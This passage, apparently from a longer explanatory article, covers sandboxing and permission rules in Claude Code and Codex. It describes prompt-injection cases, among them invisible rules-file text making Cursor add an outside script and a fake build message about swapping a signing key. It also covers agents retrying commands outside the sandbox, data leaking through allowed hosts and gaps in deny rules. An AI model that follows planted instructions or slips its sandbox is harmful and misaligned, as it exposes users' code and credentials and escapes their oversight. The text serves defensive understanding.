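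The sandbox also replaces some of the text checks. When a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, most commands inside it run without a prompt by default. Specific deny and ask rules still apply to these commands, but a general rule to ask before every shell command applies to them only in plan mode. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can also skip the prompt that Manual mode normally shows for a command it can't fully analyse. This spares users many prompts they would probably have approved anyway, but it makes mistakes in the sandbox's settings more serious.

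Text matching also helps decide which commands run outside the sandbox. In Codex, a command that matches an allow rule runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. Claude Code has a list of excluded commands, which run outside the sandbox under the usual permission rules. An unusual spelling is less useful to an attacker here, because a command that matches no pattern stays in the sandbox.

The greater danger is an exclusion pattern that matches too many commands. Anthropic warns that if a user lets an interpreter, or a script in the project folder, run outside the sandbox, Claude can write a file inside the sandbox and then run it outside.

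### Harm that the sandbox permits

A coding agent has to be able to change the project, so a sandbox normally lets it damage the project too. Codex makes the .git folder read-only, which protects the saved history but not uncommitted work. Claude Code protects only a few files in that folder, because the agent needs to write to the rest when it commits changes. OpenAI advises users to commit often so they can undo the agent's changes in small steps.

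An agent can also leak data through the sites it is allowed to contact. If it can read a project's issues on GitHub, it may also be able to publish a private file there. Anthropic says that any form of isolation that permits network access can leak whatever the agent is able to read. File and network limits depend on each other. A hijacked agent could send out the user's keys if nothing limited its network access, and it could alter the system to gain that access if nothing limited which files it could change.

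Harm can also come later, for example if an agent writes a test inside the sandbox and a developer then runs it outside with full privileges. Claude Code blocks changes to some files that would run automatically, such as shell startup files in the working folder and its own settings. It can't block changes to ordinary source code, because the agent's job is to write it.

A sandbox doesn't stop hidden instructions from changing what the model writes. In Pillar Security's demonstration, invisible text in a rules file led Cursor to add an outside script to a web page. The agent only had to edit a project file, which any useful sandbox would allow, and the script would have run in visitors' browsers. The same is true of the fake build message that tells an agent to replace a signing key. To stop such attacks, someone has to remove the instruction before the model reads it or notice the change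 before the code is used.

### When the sandbox is off or incomplete

NCC Group, a security firm, notes that some coding agents ship with their sandbox off and that the protection varies between operating systems. Even when a user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, the program by default runs commands without it if a required component is missing at startup. Users can make it exit instead. A restriction in the Linux distribution Ubuntu also prevents the sandbox from working, and Claude Code versions before 2.1.310 didn't check for that restriction at startup.

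The agent can also ask to leave. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it with a setting called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. Who approves the retry depends on the mode:

- In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt with "unsandboxed" in its title.
- In auto mode, the classifier decides.
- In the mode that skips permission prompts, the command runs without review.

An allow rule that matches a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox, so a user who once agreed to run the command inside the sandbox may have allowed it outside as well. Users can turn these retries off or add a rule that always prompts for them.

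Anthropic states that when its coding agent runs in the mode that skips prompts, sandboxed commands can contact hosts outside the allowed list unless the user or an administrator has locked the list. Codex has a full-access mode that removes both file and network limits. OpenAI generally advises against this mode but recommends it inside a container that already provides the isolation.

Some parts of an agent run outside the per-command sandbox. Claude Code's tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. Hooks, which are programs the user has set to run automatically, and local servers that supply the agent with extra tools both have the user's full access. A sandbox rule that makes a file unreadable to shell commands doesn't stop Claude's own file-reading tool. Assuming that it does is the most common mistake, according to the University of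 Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine closes this gap.

Docker, a popular program for running containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and GitHub's command-line program may fail there on Macs. Users who need these tools usually have to let them run outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends allowing access to one more folder or host instead when that is enough, because an excluded command isn't bound by any of the sandbox's limits.

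### Keeping credentials out of reach

A hijacked agent can't leak a password that it can't read. Claude Code users can make a file unreadable to sandboxed commands, or remove a variable that contains a password or token before each command starts. Users have to name the files themselves, because Claude Code has no built-in list of files to protect this way.

Sometimes a command needs a credential to do its work. For these cases, Claude Code can give it a placeholder. Suppose Ana's agent uses a token to contact GitHub:

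1. Claude Code replaces the token with a meaningless value that lasts for one session.
2. A sandboxed command puts the placeholder in a request to GitHub's programming interface.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks that Ana has permitted the token for that host.
4. The proxy substitutes the real token and sends the request on.

If the command sends the same request to a host that Ana has allowed for other purposes, that host receives only the placeholder. The method requires Ana to let the proxy decrypt traffic, which it doesn't do by default. She should also name the hosts that may receive the token, because otherwise the proxy generally supplies it to every allowed host.

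The placeholder keeps a hijacked agent from stealing the token but not from misusing it. The agent could still ask GitHub to delete something, and the proxy would attach the real token to the request. Combining the placeholder with a token that has few permissions is safer. Claude Code's cloud sessions do something similar. According to Anthropic, the user's GitHub credential never enters the virtual machine, and the proxy that attaches it blocks branch deletion.

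The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex runs a setup phase that can use secrets and the network to install the software a project needs. It then removes the secrets before the agent starts work. This works for a password used to download packages, but not for one the agent needs during the task.

### Limits after reading an outsider's text

Codex's cloud version also runs the agent phase offline by default. The agent may read a planted instruction in the project, but by then it has neither the secrets nor a connection to send them through. This protection works even if nothing recognises the instruction, so invisible characters make no difference. However, developers can turn internet access back on, and many tasks need it.

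Web pages are harder to isolate because an agent often looks something up in the middle of a task. By default, Codex searches an index of pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live ones. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to injected instructions but that users should still distrust the results. OpenAI (2026) reports that it requires the index, the sandbox and a list of permitted sites when its own employees use Codex.

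When Claude Code fetches a page, a separate model call usually reads it and gives the main agent an answer instead of the raw text. An instruction in the page is less likely to reach the main agent this way, though the first model could repeat or obey it. This resembles normalisation, but a model's summary is less predictable than a fixed rule for deleting characters.

Users themselves can also separate reading from acting. In Codex's read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them, run commands or use the network. If the user also turns off approval requests, the agent can only read. An agent that sorts bug reports from strangers could work this way and pass its findings to a person. If another agent acts on those findings, they should still count as untrusted text.

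### Security boundary or convenience?

Anthropic says that a permission rule against a shell command is not a security boundary, and it calls patterns that restrict a command's arguments "fragile", although the same page introduces permission rules as a way to specify "exactly what the agent is allowed to do and what it can't". A rule that denies the whole shell tool removes it from the agent, which leaves no shell command to disguise but also makes the agent much less useful.

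OpenAI's command rules control only what may run outside the sandbox. The company labels them experimental but says that splitting a chain of commands "prevents dangerous commands from being smuggled in alongside safe ones". Its own staff use the rules partly to save time, by letting Codex inspect GitHub pages without asking, and partly to block or review risky commands. OpenAI's *Sandbox* uses the word "boundary" only for the sandbox.

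Anthropic has also become more cautious in how it describes its sandbox. An older version of its manual stated that the sandbox "ensures your system remains secure" even after a successful prompt injection. The current version states that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary".

Users get mixed advice about deny rules. The University of Vermont recommends them for anything Claude should never touch, and says users can't override a rule set by an administrator. Even a rule that users can't override has gaps. According to Anthropic, a rule against reading a file applies to Claude's file tools and to shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to a script that opens the file itself. Vermont does explain that shell commands also need the sandbox. Slides from UT Austin describe deny patterns for commands more modestly, as protection against accidents.

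The developer Pete Freitag was surprised that an early version of Claude Code would display a blocked file through an ordinary shell command. A later version asked before doing so. These few examples can't show what most users believe, but the word "deny" will probably lead someone who hasn't read the manual closely to expect more from a rule that may stop only one way of writing a command.
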